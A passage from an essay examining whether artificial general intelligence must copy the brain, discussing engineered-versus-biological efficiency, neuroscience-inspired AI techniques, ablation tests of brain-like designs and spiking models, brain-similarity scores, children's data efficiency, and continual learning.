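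After machines matched muscle, they succeeded at flight but not at running, partly because the standards differ. The Wright Flyer flew far worse than any albatross, but it counted as a success because it flew at all. A running robot has to run as well as an animal. AGI also has to match people across a broad range of work, so a machine that could merely think would not be enough.

Robots have since caught up on some measures. Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026) reports that in April a robot built by the phone maker Honor finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. The winning robot a year earlier took 2 hours 40 minutes. To stop the motors from overheating, Honor adapted a liquid-cooling system from its phones, a solution that draws little on human anatomy. Krywko's *Watch a robot dog run a marathon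 faster than the average human* (2026) describes a four-legged robot, Raibo2, that completed a marathon in November 2024 on one battery charge in under four hours and twenty minutes.

*Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) finds, however, that four-legged robots still have much lower top speeds than animals. Their best performance rises roughly with motor strength, but the paper argues that stronger motors alone won't close the gap, because animals also gain speed from their body shape, elastic muscles and tendons, and gait.

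Comparisons of efficiency depend just as much on the measure. In AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), the best animal carried its weight two to eight times as far per unit of energy as the best machine. When weight was ignored, the best animal flew 3,000 to 20,000 times as far per unit of energy. *Flights of wonder*, a short account of the project, concluded that "evolution mostly won."

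In 2022 AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered plane, to its comparison. The Zephyr beat the albatross by a factor of about 50 when weight was included, but on distance alone the monarch butterfly was still about 200 times ahead. The Zephyr's score leaves out the sunlight it collects in flight, though the animals' scores leave out the energy they get from the wind. With only two animals and ten machines in the comparison, adding one aircraft reversed one of the two results.

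Paul Christiano's informal comparison covers more kinds of device. His figures are rough, and some come from quick guesses.

| Device | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Uses a few hundred times more energy |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Uses 10 to 100 times more energy |
| Light sensor | Eye | Performs 1,000 to 10,000 times worse for the same power |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Captures energy more efficiently, but takes about 10,000 times longer to repay the energy spent making it |
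| Nvidia V100 chip | Brain | Does 10 to 100 times less computing per watt |

In Christiano's comparisons, the typical engineered device needed 100 to 1,000 times more energy or mass than its natural counterpart for the same performance. Most of these devices are still useful, which supports Kokotajlo's claim that engineers can often succeed without matching nature's efficiency. But if the same is true of AGI, the first one might need more resources than a brain. That would contradict the weaker form of claim (c), which treats the brain's computing as an upper limit.

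According to *Biological Anchors*, Cotra used comparisons of this kind when she assumed that a machine would need ten times as much computing as the brain. The table is a weak basis for that number. Energy and mass don't measure computing, and the row about the brain can't be used to check the estimate of the brain's speed, because Christiano had to assume a speed of up to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to fill it in.

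AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* describes a broader study but lists no results. The problems engineers have already solved will be the easiest to include in any such study. Christiano left out many of the liver's functions because nobody understood them well enough to replace them, and he worried that the hardest things biology does would tend to be missing for the same reason.

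## What have AI engineers taken from the brain, and does it help?

Engineers have borrowed several general ideas from research on brains and animal behaviour but kept very little of the biology. Some still matter, especially networks of simple units and learning from reward. But much of what AI can do in 2026 comes from exact backpropagation, transformers and very large collections of text, which have no close counterpart in the brain. In the few controlled tests of newer brain-like designs, the brain-like part has usually added little ability. Designs that imitate the spikes of neurons may save energy, though probably much less than the largest published estimates.

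### Four borrowed ideas

The oldest idea AI engineers took from the brain is the model neuron, an on-off switch that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943. A cell with two inputs computes "and" if it fires only when both are active, and "or" if one is enough. These cells could not learn, which is why Rosenblatt's adjustable weights mattered so much. The idea also spread beyond AI when John von Neumann used McCulloch and Pitts's notation in 1945 to describe the circuits of the EDVAC, an early computer, though people don't generally think of ordinary computers as copies of the brain.

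Convolution, a way of processing images, came from studies of vision. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place, while others responded to the same edge anywhere in a small area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that the second type combined signals from several cells of the first type. Shankar and colleagues credit this work with inspiring convolutional networks. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers based on the two types of cell. By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues were using backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten digits.

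A convolutional network slides a small filter across the whole image to detect the same pattern everywhere. If each of a million units had its own connection to every pixel of a million-pixel image, the layer would need 10¹² weights. A three-by-three-pixel filter needs nine for an image of any size. The cortex can't share weights like this, because cells in different places have separate synapses. Engineers kept the local patterns and the tolerance for small shifts from the visual cortex, but dropped spikes and most of the feedback between visual areas.

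Later work suggests that the main benefit of convolution is that networks need less training data. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained transformers on images, with hardly any of convolution's structure built in. The transformers did worse than convolutional networks after training on about 1.3 million images, but matched or beat them after training on 300 million.

Learning from reward has a less direct connection to neuroscience. In 1988 Richard Sutton, who had been modelling how animals learn to expect rewards, published a general method called temporal-difference learning. The learner estimates the value V of each situation, meaning the reward it expects from there on. After each step it calculates an error:

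δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

Here r is the reward it has just received, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes rewards further in the future count for less. A positive error raises the estimate for the current situation, and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose that a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1, with γ set to 1. At first the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. Once the monkey has learned what the light means, the unexpected light produces the error of 1, and the juice produces 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is −1. Wolfram Schultz had recorded dopamine cells in monkeys that behaved much like this. They fired at unexpected juice, fired at the light instead once the monkey had learned what it meant, and went quiet when expected juice did not come. Computer scientists already had the algorithm when Schultz,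 Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed in 1997 that these cells signal the error in Sutton's equation.

Experience replay has a similar history. Long-Ji Lin described it in 1992 as a way for a program to learn repeatedly from stored experiences. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had fired together while the rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. DeepMind researchers cited such findings when they used replay in a system that learned to play Atari games. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that learns from them in order keeps adjusting to whatever is on the screen. To avoid this, DeepMind's system stored its last million frames and trained on random samples of them.

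Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues (2015) measured how much replay helped by switching it off and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The system's score fell from 317 to 10 on the game Breakout and from 2,894 to 1,003 on Seaquest. This is good evidence that an idea with a counterpart in the brain can greatly improve performance. But the engineers needed only the general principle. Their random sampling was much cruder than the hippocampus's replay.

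### What drives current systems

Backpropagation works out how much each unit contributed to a mistake. For unit i, which sends signals to several later units j, the calculation is:

error of i = f′(total input to i) × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × error of j

The term f′ measures how much the unit's output would change if its input changed slightly. The term wᵢⱼ is harder for a brain to implement, because the error has to travel backwards through exactly the same weights that carried the signal forwards. Synapses mostly carry signals in one direction, and no known mechanism gives a neuron a precise record of the synapses further along.

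In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn simple tasks even when it sends errors back through fixed random weights, which a brain could more plausibly do. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested this and other biologically motivated methods on a large set of photographs, and all of them did far worse than backpropagation. A year later Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly closed the gap by letting the return weights learn to match the forward ones. The brain may therefore do something similar to backpropagation, but engineers adopted backpropagation without knowing whether it does.

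The transformer is even further from a borrowed design. Its central operation, attention, calculates a list of numbers called a query for the current word and compares it with a key for each earlier word. It then takes an average of the earlier words' values v, weighted by how well the keys match:

output = Σₛ exp(q·kₛ)vₛ / Σₛ exp(q·kₛ)

If two earlier words have matching scores of 2 and 0, they get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Unlike a person remembering a book, the network keeps an exact entry for every earlier word. A text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons.

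Shankar and colleagues argue that attention mirrors mechanisms in the cortex. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that attention is also mathematically equivalent to one step of retrieval in an updated Hopfield network, a model that recovers whole memories from fragments. But the Google team that introduced the transformer in 2017 designed it for translation. They removed the recurrent loops of earlier language networks so that the network could train on all the words of a sentence at once. That made it less like a brain, which is full of loops. Overmann lists recurrence, spikes and learning from single experiences among the features that deep networks lack.

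The training data differ just as much. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over 80 years would read about 3.5 billion words, while developers train language models on trillions. Developers have also increased effective compute roughly tenfold a year, as covered in the section on forecasts, and neuroscience suggested neither this much data nor this growth in compute.

### The case for neuroscience and the bitter lesson

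The best-known defence of neuroscience as a guide is *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and three colleagues. They argued that the brain can suggest new algorithms and help engineers choose among existing ones. If engineers invent a method and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, that is a reason to think the method could form part of a general intelligence. Research on dopamine gives reward learning this kind of support. Hassabis and his colleagues wanted engineers to learn from the brain's goals and algorithms rather than copy its cells.

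In *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Anthony Zador and 26 colleagues, including LeCun, made the stronger claim that AI needs basic neuroscience research to progress. Their reason was that animals have physical skills that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years, long before anyone spoke or played chess. They proposed an "embodied Turing test" that would compare artificial animals with real ones, for example by requiring an artificial beaver to build a dam.

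Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from 70 years of AI research. He concluded that engineers should rely on search and learning, which keep improving as computing gets cheaper. In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a program, and this helps at first. Progress then stalls, and a more general method overtakes the program by using much more computation. In 1997 a computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to write down what good players understand. The same thing happened in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

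His argument is compatible with taking a general learning method from the brain, but probably not with copying a detailed map of how the brain represents objects or space, because he thinks a program should discover such things for itself. In most of his examples, people programmed in the way they believed they thought, which is introspection and has little to do with neurons. He also lists convolution among the few ideas that modern vision systems kept, and his own field is learning from reward.

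One weakness of the argument is that it gives engineers no estimate of how long to wait for more computation. It works best where a program can practise easily, as in a board game. A robot that breaks when it falls cannot practise a billion times in the real world, so Zador's case is stronger for robots. People also have to design the general methods. The transformer, which let developers make better use of their computers, was a human design.

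*Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) argues that scaling alone cannot produce AGI because language models lack planning, lasting memory and contact with the physical world. It describes Tree of Thoughts, a technique in which a model explores several lines of reasoning and backtracks from bad ones. The technique raised GPT-4's success rate on a number puzzle from 4% to 74%. The gain came from search, without a larger model, so it fits Sutton's lesson at least as well as the paper's argument.

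### What AI in late 2026 shows about necessity

Language models have since moved well beyond the puzzles of 2023, with METR time horizons of up to 27 hours. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the field's most important result of the year so far. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a full year.

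No one built these systems by copying a brain's neurons or connections, so each result shows that the ability in question does not require a copy. For example, it is no longer reasonable to say that original mathematics needs whatever it is that neurons do. How far these results count against claim (a), that AGI needs a copied brain, depends on the definition of AGI.

If AGI means matching a well-educated adult across many mental abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, current systems already cover much of the range. A defender of claim (a) must now name an ability that is still missing and explain why only neurons could supply it. The evidence is less complete for the economic definition in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in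 March. That is still far from doing most jobs, but nothing about the remaining tasks obviously requires copying the brain.

Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. Overmann also prefers to judge intelligence by learning, since children are generally intelligent without knowing much. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that a system without copied neurons can handle unfamiliar puzzles, but not that it learns everything as efficiently as a child. The case against claim (a) is therefore good but incomplete under Chollet's definition. Gubrud's definition required a system to rival the brain's complexity, so test results cannot settle the claim under that definition.

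The evidence is weaker against the looser claim that AGI needs some of the brain's general principles, because today's models are still large networks of simple units that learn by adjusting their connections. To find out whether copying more of the brain would help, researchers have to add or remove a brain-like feature and measure the difference.

### Testing a brain-like hierarchy

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million weights. Its developers took inspiration from how the brain processes information at several speeds. HRM has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, and the two take turns updating a shared internal state. Sapient reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The result attracted millions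 of views online.

ARC Prize tested HRM that August and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which is impressive for such a small network, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then replaced the two-speed hierarchy with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM's score, although nobody had tuned its settings. That gap may not be due to the hierarchy, because HRM also used more computation than the transformer.

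Most of the performance came from other parts of the system. HRM repeatedly feeds its answer back into itself to revise it. One revision raised the score by 13 points, and using eight passes instead of one doubled it. Training with revisions mattered more than making them during the test. When tested with a single pass, a network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with only one.

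The other large contribution came from training on the test puzzles' own examples. The developers trained HRM on the example pairs from 960 puzzles, including the 400 later used to test it, but not on the test answers. When ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from those 400, it still scored 31%. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a label learned in training, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose label wasn't in its training data.

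Repeated revision arguably resembles the brain's own loops, but ARC Prize compares the method to the Universal Transformer, an earlier machine-learning design. The feature that Sapient presented as brain-inspired made little difference.

A follow-up, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, drops the hierarchy and uses a single network with about 7 million weights to revise its answers repeatedly. According to ARC Prize, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. That is slightly better than HRM, with a simpler network a quarter of the size. But it has the same weakness as HRM. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that replacing a puzzle's label with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero. Voting among 1,000 attempts at altered versions of each puzzle accounted for almost 11 points of the score.

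### Spiking language models

Spikes are a more literal borrowing from the brain. Engineers use them mainly because a suitable chip can stay idle wherever there is no spike. The largest attempts to use spikes in language models come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) built their smaller model from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which they changed in two ways.

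First, they replaced its attention with kinds that need less computation. Some layers use only the most recent 4,000 or so tokens (words or parts of words). Others compress all the text so far into a summary of fixed size. Second, they converted the numbers that pass between units into spikes. One of their codes works like binary notation, so the number 5, or 101 in binary, takes two spikes instead of five. The model uses the whole number when it runs on an ordinary graphics chip. They also removed the voltage leak found in standard models of spiking neurons because it made training unstable and added needless complexity.

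The finished model recovered almost 90% of the original's performance. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 65.8 compared with Qwen's 74.2. Most of the loss came from the new attention. Adding spikes and lower-precision weights reduced the average score on a separate group of tests only slightly, from 70.0 to 68.8.

Pan and colleagues stress that the conversion took about 150 billion tokens, around 2% of what training a model from scratch usually needs. But the model inherited what Qwen had learned from 18 trillion tokens, so this does not show that spiking networks learn from less data. With a million tokens of input, the model began its answer 26.5 times sooner than Qwen because its attention does not compare every token with every other, which has little to do with spikes. The team likens the compressed summary to human memory, but machine-learning researchers developed that method,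 and models without spikes use it too.

The second version, *SpikingBrain2.0*, is better but has the same pattern of results. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted a smaller and newer model, Qwen3-4B, using less than a tenth as much text. Averaged over eight tests, the converted model scored 66.3 and the original 69.6. The gap was much larger in hard mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the version trained for reasoning scored 33%, compared with 77% for Qwen's reasoning model. Further training with that model as a teacher raised the score to 47%. The team attributes this gap to a lack of equally difficult training problems, which is plausible, since more practice did help. Neither version shows that spikes make a language model more capable.

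### Do spikes save energy?

The case for energy is better, although the most striking number is misleading. Pan and colleagues estimated that their first model's arithmetic would use 97.7% less energy on suitable hardware. A standard multiplication and addition on 16-bit numbers takes about 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Their model needs an average of 1.13 spikes in its place, each of which triggers an addition that takes 0.03 picojoules:

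1.13 × 0.03 ≈ 0.034 picojoules

But the same operation on 8-bit numbers takes 0.23 picojoules without spikes. Rounding numbers to fewer bits (quantisation) therefore accounts for about 87% of the saving. The 97.7% figure also leaves out the energy needed to fetch numbers from memory and, according to the team, assumes idealised hardware.

*STEP* (2025), a set of benchmarks for spiking transformers, includes memory in its estimates. It compares three versions of a small network with about 30 million weights.

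| Version | Arithmetic (millijoules) | Memory (millijoules) | Total (millijoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 41.77 | 1.39 | 43.16 |
| Quantised | 16.34 | 0.17 | 16.51 |
| Spiking | 11.57 | 5.59 | 17.16 |

Arithmetic with spikes takes fewer resources, but a spiking neuron has to store its voltage and update it at every time step. The extra memory traffic cancels the whole advantage over the quantised network.

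Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, worked out when spikes would be worthwhile. They paired each spiking network with a quantised twin that can express the same values. A neuron that runs for five time steps can fire between zero and five times, which gives six possible values, so its twin needs three bits. For arithmetic alone, the spiking network uses less energy if roughly:

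T × s < k × (1 − z)

Here T is the number of time steps, s is the share of steps in which a neuron fires, k is the energy used by a multiplication and addition relative to a single addition, and z is the share of the twin's values that are zero. If k is 3 and half the values are zero, neurons running for five steps can fire in up to 30% of them and still meet the condition. Accounting for data movement makes the condition much stricter, since each spike requires reading the weights again. Yan and colleagues found that, on typical hardware for spiking networks, neurons running for five steps have to fire in fewer than 5.7% of them.

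Neurons in SpikingBrain's first version fire in about 31% of time steps. The model may still pass the test, because the 5.7% limit applies to networks that express a number by how often a neuron fires, and binary coding packs more information into each spike. Other estimates are more favourable. *Energy-Efficient and Dequantization-Free Q-LLMs* (2025) calculates savings of up to 78.5% compared with GPTQ, a common quantisation method, when the movement of data is included. In a simulated chip design, Pan and colleagues found that their second model's spiking circuit used 317 milliwatts, 46.5% less than the 593 used by an 8-bit circuit. That comparison covers only the part of the chip that multiplies matrices.

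A saving of about half would be valuable in a phone or a robot, but it would improve the model's reasoning only if the developer spent the money saved on a larger model or more training.

*STEP* also raises doubts about how these networks work. When the researchers froze random settings in the part of a spiking transformer that directs its attention, its accuracy on a set of small photographs barely changed, falling from 95.1% to 95.0%. When they cut its convolutional layers from four to one, accuracy fell to 78.2%. For recognising these pictures, convolution, the older borrowing from the visual cortex, mattered much more than the spike-based attention mechanism.

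### Do more capable models resemble the brain?

If the brain's way of working were the only good one, AI models might become more like it as they improved. Researchers test this with brain-similarity scores. They show the same pictures to a monkey and to a network, and fit a formula that predicts each recorded neuron's response from the activity of the network's units. Then they check the predictions on new pictures. Neurons are noisy, so even a perfect model could not predict them exactly, and the score allows for this:

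score = correlation achieved / highest correlation the noise allows

A model that achieves 0.4 where the maximum is 0.8 scores 0.5.

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognising objects also better predicted the activity of neurons in the monkey's higher visual areas. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues combined several such tests into a public ranking, Brain-Score, in 2018. The networks' similarity to the brain rose with their accuracy at first, but the link weakened among networks that classified more than about 70% of a standard set of photographs correctly. Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf later compared over 600 vision models and found that larger models kept making choices more like people's, while their similarity to neurons levelled off.

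Language models followed a similar course, though the studies partly disagree. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues reported that models better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better in people who were reading or listening. In 2023 Richard Antonello and colleagues found that predictions of brain activity kept improving as models grew, up to 30 billion weights. But in *From Language to Cognition* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues followed models through training and found that their similarity to the brain's language areas mostly tracked their command of grammar. The models' knowledge and reasoning kept improving after that, but were less closely linked to brain similarity. Once models predicted words better than people do, the link between word prediction and brain similarity faded. One explanation is that people do much of their reasoning outside the language areas,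 so comparing models with those areas would miss it.

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that a model can predict brain activity for the wrong reasons, so a high score may not mean much. In photographs, an object's shape usually goes together with its texture. A network that recognises elephants by their skin may therefore predict the responses of a brain that recognises them by their outline. To find out which feature a network uses, researchers have to change one at a time. When Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures of a cat with an elephant's skin, people usually answered "cat" and standard networks usually answered "elephant". The scores alone would not have revealed this difference. Much larger vision models have since moved closer to people on this test.

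The same problem affects studies of language. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart look alike whatever the person is reading. If researchers randomly split the scans into data for fitting and data for testing, many test scans will have been taken within seconds of scans used for fitting. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that, with a random split, a feature that recorded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than language models did. With a stricter split, much of what the models could still predict came from simple properties such as a sentence's length and a word's position in it.

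The scores are therefore weak evidence that capable systems must converge on the brain's methods. Even a reliable link would not establish the cause, since a network and a brain that learn to recognise the same objects may become alike because the task is the same.

### Training models on brain data

A more direct test is to make a model more like a brain and see whether it improves. In 2018 Ruth Fong, Walter Scheirer and David Cox used brain scans of a person looking at pictures to decide which pictures to weight most heavily when training an image classifier. This improved accuracy a great deal when the classifier used older, hand-designed features, and less when it used features from a modern convolutional network.

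Other researchers have used the brain to try to make networks more reliable. In 2020, Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues put a fixed model of the primary visual cortex in front of ordinary networks. The combined networks were much harder to fool with small, deliberately misleading changes to a picture, but they lost a few points of accuracy on normal pictures. Dapello and colleagues later trained a network partly on brain recordings from monkeys, which made it harder to fool and made its mistakes more like people's. These results suggest that brain data can help with particular weaknesses, but they are not evidence of broader intelligence.

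One well-known attempt to train a vision system on brain signals relied on a flawed experiment. In 2017 Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that they could tell which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at from electrical signals on the scalp, with about 83% accuracy. They then trained a vision system to reproduce the features they had found. But their volunteers had seen all the pictures of each kind in a row, and Ren Li and colleagues showed that the classifier was probably recognising slow changes in the signals over time. When they mixed up the order of the pictures, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

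In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes extending this kind of training to large general-purpose models. He reasons that text records only what people choose to write down, while brain activity also reflects how they arrived at it. In one of his two methods, signals from a person's brain would help judge a model's answers, alongside or in place of the ratings developers use now. In the other, brain recordings of people thinking would guide the model's step-by-step reasoning. He presents no experiment and describes the approach as largely unexplored for higher mental functions.

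The idea depends on brain recordings containing useful information that people's words and actions do not. The brain itself probably contains such information, but current scanners may not capture it. A typical functional MRI scan divides the brain into small cubes that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons, and it measures changes in blood flow that lag several seconds behind the neurons' activity. Recordings are also expensive and scarce compared with text, so Donoso would save them for the few training steps where he expects them to help most. A convincing test would train two copies of the same model, one with real recordings and one with recordings shuffled among the tasks, and compare their results on problems that neither had seen.

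## Which human abilities does AI still lack, and does closing the gap need the brain?

Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that developers use to train a language model. People also keep learning all their lives, whereas a model's weights usually stay fixed after training. The brain does all this on about 20 watts. The way people learn leads some researchers to suspect that the brain has a much better learning algorithm than today's AI, but none of these differences shows that a machine must copy neurons. As of late 2026, the energy gap mostly affects the cost of AI, and the lack of continual learning is probably the most serious limit on its abilities.

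### How much less data do children need?

Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, or at most 30 to 40 million by age three, according to Frank's *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) gives estimates of 6 to 60 million by age five. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) puts the total at about 350 million for the average person of college age. Developers often train language models on 10¹² to 10¹³ words, according to *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026). The top of that range is nearly 30,000 times the college-age total.

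Commercial developers have little reason to train models on as few words as possible. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits teams to 10 million or 100 million words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. The main test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and individual people score about 90%. With 10 million words, a system from 2021 scored 73%, the 2023 winner 80% and the 2024 winner 81%. The 2025 winner did no better. With 100 million words, the best score was 86%.

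These scores suggest that much of the gap in basic grammar came from how developers train their models. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a small conventional model needed about 230 billion words to reach 80.5% on BLiMP. The 2024 BabyLM winner matched that score with 10 million words, 23,000 times fewer. The two studies may have scored the test differently. BabyLM systems also read their text several times, but even after 100 readings, the conventional model would have read more than 200 times as many words.

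The 2024 winner combined next-word prediction with filling in hidden words. Making the training more like childhood has helped much less. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using speech addressed to children or from ordering the text by hand from simple to complex. Small models also still fail at constructions that children master. Models trained on up to 50 million words did barely better than chance at forming questions. A child has heard about 50 million words by age five, when many studies find adult-like syntax.

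Children also get better at learning as they go. Frank analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 young children could say. Leaving out constants, his model is:

log-odds of saying a word = child's efficiency + κ × log(age) − word's difficulty

If κ is 1, each word a child hears counts equally at every age. Frank's estimates of κ range from 10.6 to 13.3. If the odds that a one-year-old says a particular word are 1 to 100, six months later they would be 1.5 to 100 with a κ of 1, but about 87 to 100 with a κ of 11. Language models he trained on 24 million words of speech to children had values around 1. He suggests that children's learning accelerates because their memory matures and they use the words they know to work out new ones. Some of the acceleration may reflect a growing ability to speak, because the parents reported what children said, not what they understood.

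### Models trained on children's recordings

Other researchers train models on video from head cameras worn by children. Feng and colleagues used only the transcripts, from 20 families. A small GPT-2 model scored 58% on a simple grammar test, where guessing scores 50%, after training on the 725,600 tokens from the family that recorded the most. Trained on all 2.8 million tokens, it scored 67% but remained at chance on a test of everyday knowledge. The transcripts contain less than a child hears, however. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) stresses that even its larger collection of 4.67 million words covers only part of children's experience.

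Adding the pictures has not helped much with language so far. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two standard kinds of vision-language model on 863 hours of children's video and asked them to match words and sentences to images. The models scored 53.6% and 50.5%, where guessing would score 50%. The same designs scored 66.5% and 61.9% when trained on a similar quantity of captioned photographs. Captions describe the picture, whereas parents often talk about things the child isn't looking at. When the team randomly reassigned more and more of the captions, scores fell steadily to chance, which is good evidence that this mismatch causes the failure. Children cope with it, perhaps by following a speaker's gaze or pointing.

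For vision alone, the gap has narrowed a great deal. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) gave a network one full frame of video and a tenth of a frame from a fraction of a second later, and trained it to fill in the rest of the later frame. This requires the network to learn how things move. The researchers can then find an object by simulating a shift in one small patch of it and checking which other pixels the network predicts will move too. After training on 868 hours of video from 34 children, the network judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy. It also rivalled several systems that had learned to outline objects from human labels.

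A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it processed the video only once, in the order the child experienced it. But the network does not learn the names of things, and the researchers wrote the procedures that extract depth and objects from its predictions. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have built similar procedures into the brain.

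Poor data efficiency mainly makes training expensive when text is plentiful, but it can also limit what a model can do when examples are scarce, as in robotics or the unwritten practices of one company. Kokotajlo thought data efficiency was a promising candidate for something AGI needs that will remain hard to build. The results from vision weaken the case that it will remain hard, since a well-chosen training task made such a difference without copying any neurons.

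### A childhood, or evolution as well?

The comparison with a child's 50 million words, like the lifetime anchor, leaves out evolution. Counting it can reverse the result.

Neurons first appeared very roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago, and 20 years last about 6 × 10⁸ seconds. A single line of our ancestors has therefore lived through about 16 million childhoods. If each was worth the 350 million words that a student has encountered, the total is:

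1.6 × 10⁷ × 3.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁵ words' worth of experience

That is about 600 times what the largest models are trained on. It is only an illustration, and nobody has a good figure for evolution's share. Most of those ancestors had no language, and natural selection depends on how many offspring an animal leaves, not on everything it sees. But the total also leaves out all the animals that died without descendants, even though their failures were part of selection.

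The result also depends on whether visual data is counted. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second to the brain. At that rate, a child who has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four has received around 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes through both eyes. At six bytes a word, 10¹³ words come to only 6 × 10¹³ bytes. But children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so most of that visual data can't be essential.

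| What counts as the person's training | Amount | A model trained on 10¹³ words gets |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard by age five | 5 × 10⁷ words | 200,000 times as much |
| Words encountered by college age | 3.5 × 10⁸ words | About 30,000 times as much |
| Visual data by age four | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes | Less than half as much |
| Evolution plus 20 years | 6 × 10¹⁵ words' worth | About 600 times less |

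Genes could pass on very little of the experience evolution used, however much that was. A model's training text is about 80,000 times larger than the human genome. Byrnes argues from the number of genes that evolution passed on compact rules for growth and learning. If so, engineers who found equally good rules could write them into a program without repeating evolution.

Childhood is therefore a fair baseline for judging how much better a learning algorithm could be, but not for judging whether AI developers have been wasteful, because they had to find a design as well as train it.

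A tester needs neither baseline to judge whether a finished system is generally intelligent. The tester can give an adult and a trained model the same unfamiliar task and compare how much experience each needs to master it. Measured this way, the data gap varies by task and may be small where the model already has relevant knowledge.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning means that a system keeps improving throughout its existence. Most language models don't do this by themselves. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a user who explains something to a model that has no memory of it in the next conversation.

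The simplest remedy is to save notes and let the model read them again. This can work very well over a short period, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Changing the model's weights is harder. The same weights serve many skills, so training on new material can damage old abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers also have to work out which parts of a messy record of someone's work are worth learning from.

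A discussion of Byrnes's post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* mentions a partial solution from the company Sakana AI. Its Doc-to-LoRA system, published in February 2026, uses a second network to turn a document into a small patch for the model's weights, without a separate round of training. The patch can be small because it stores only two thin tables of numbers, and multiplying them gives a full-sized change. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 17 million numbers, but a typical patch for it might need only 65,536.

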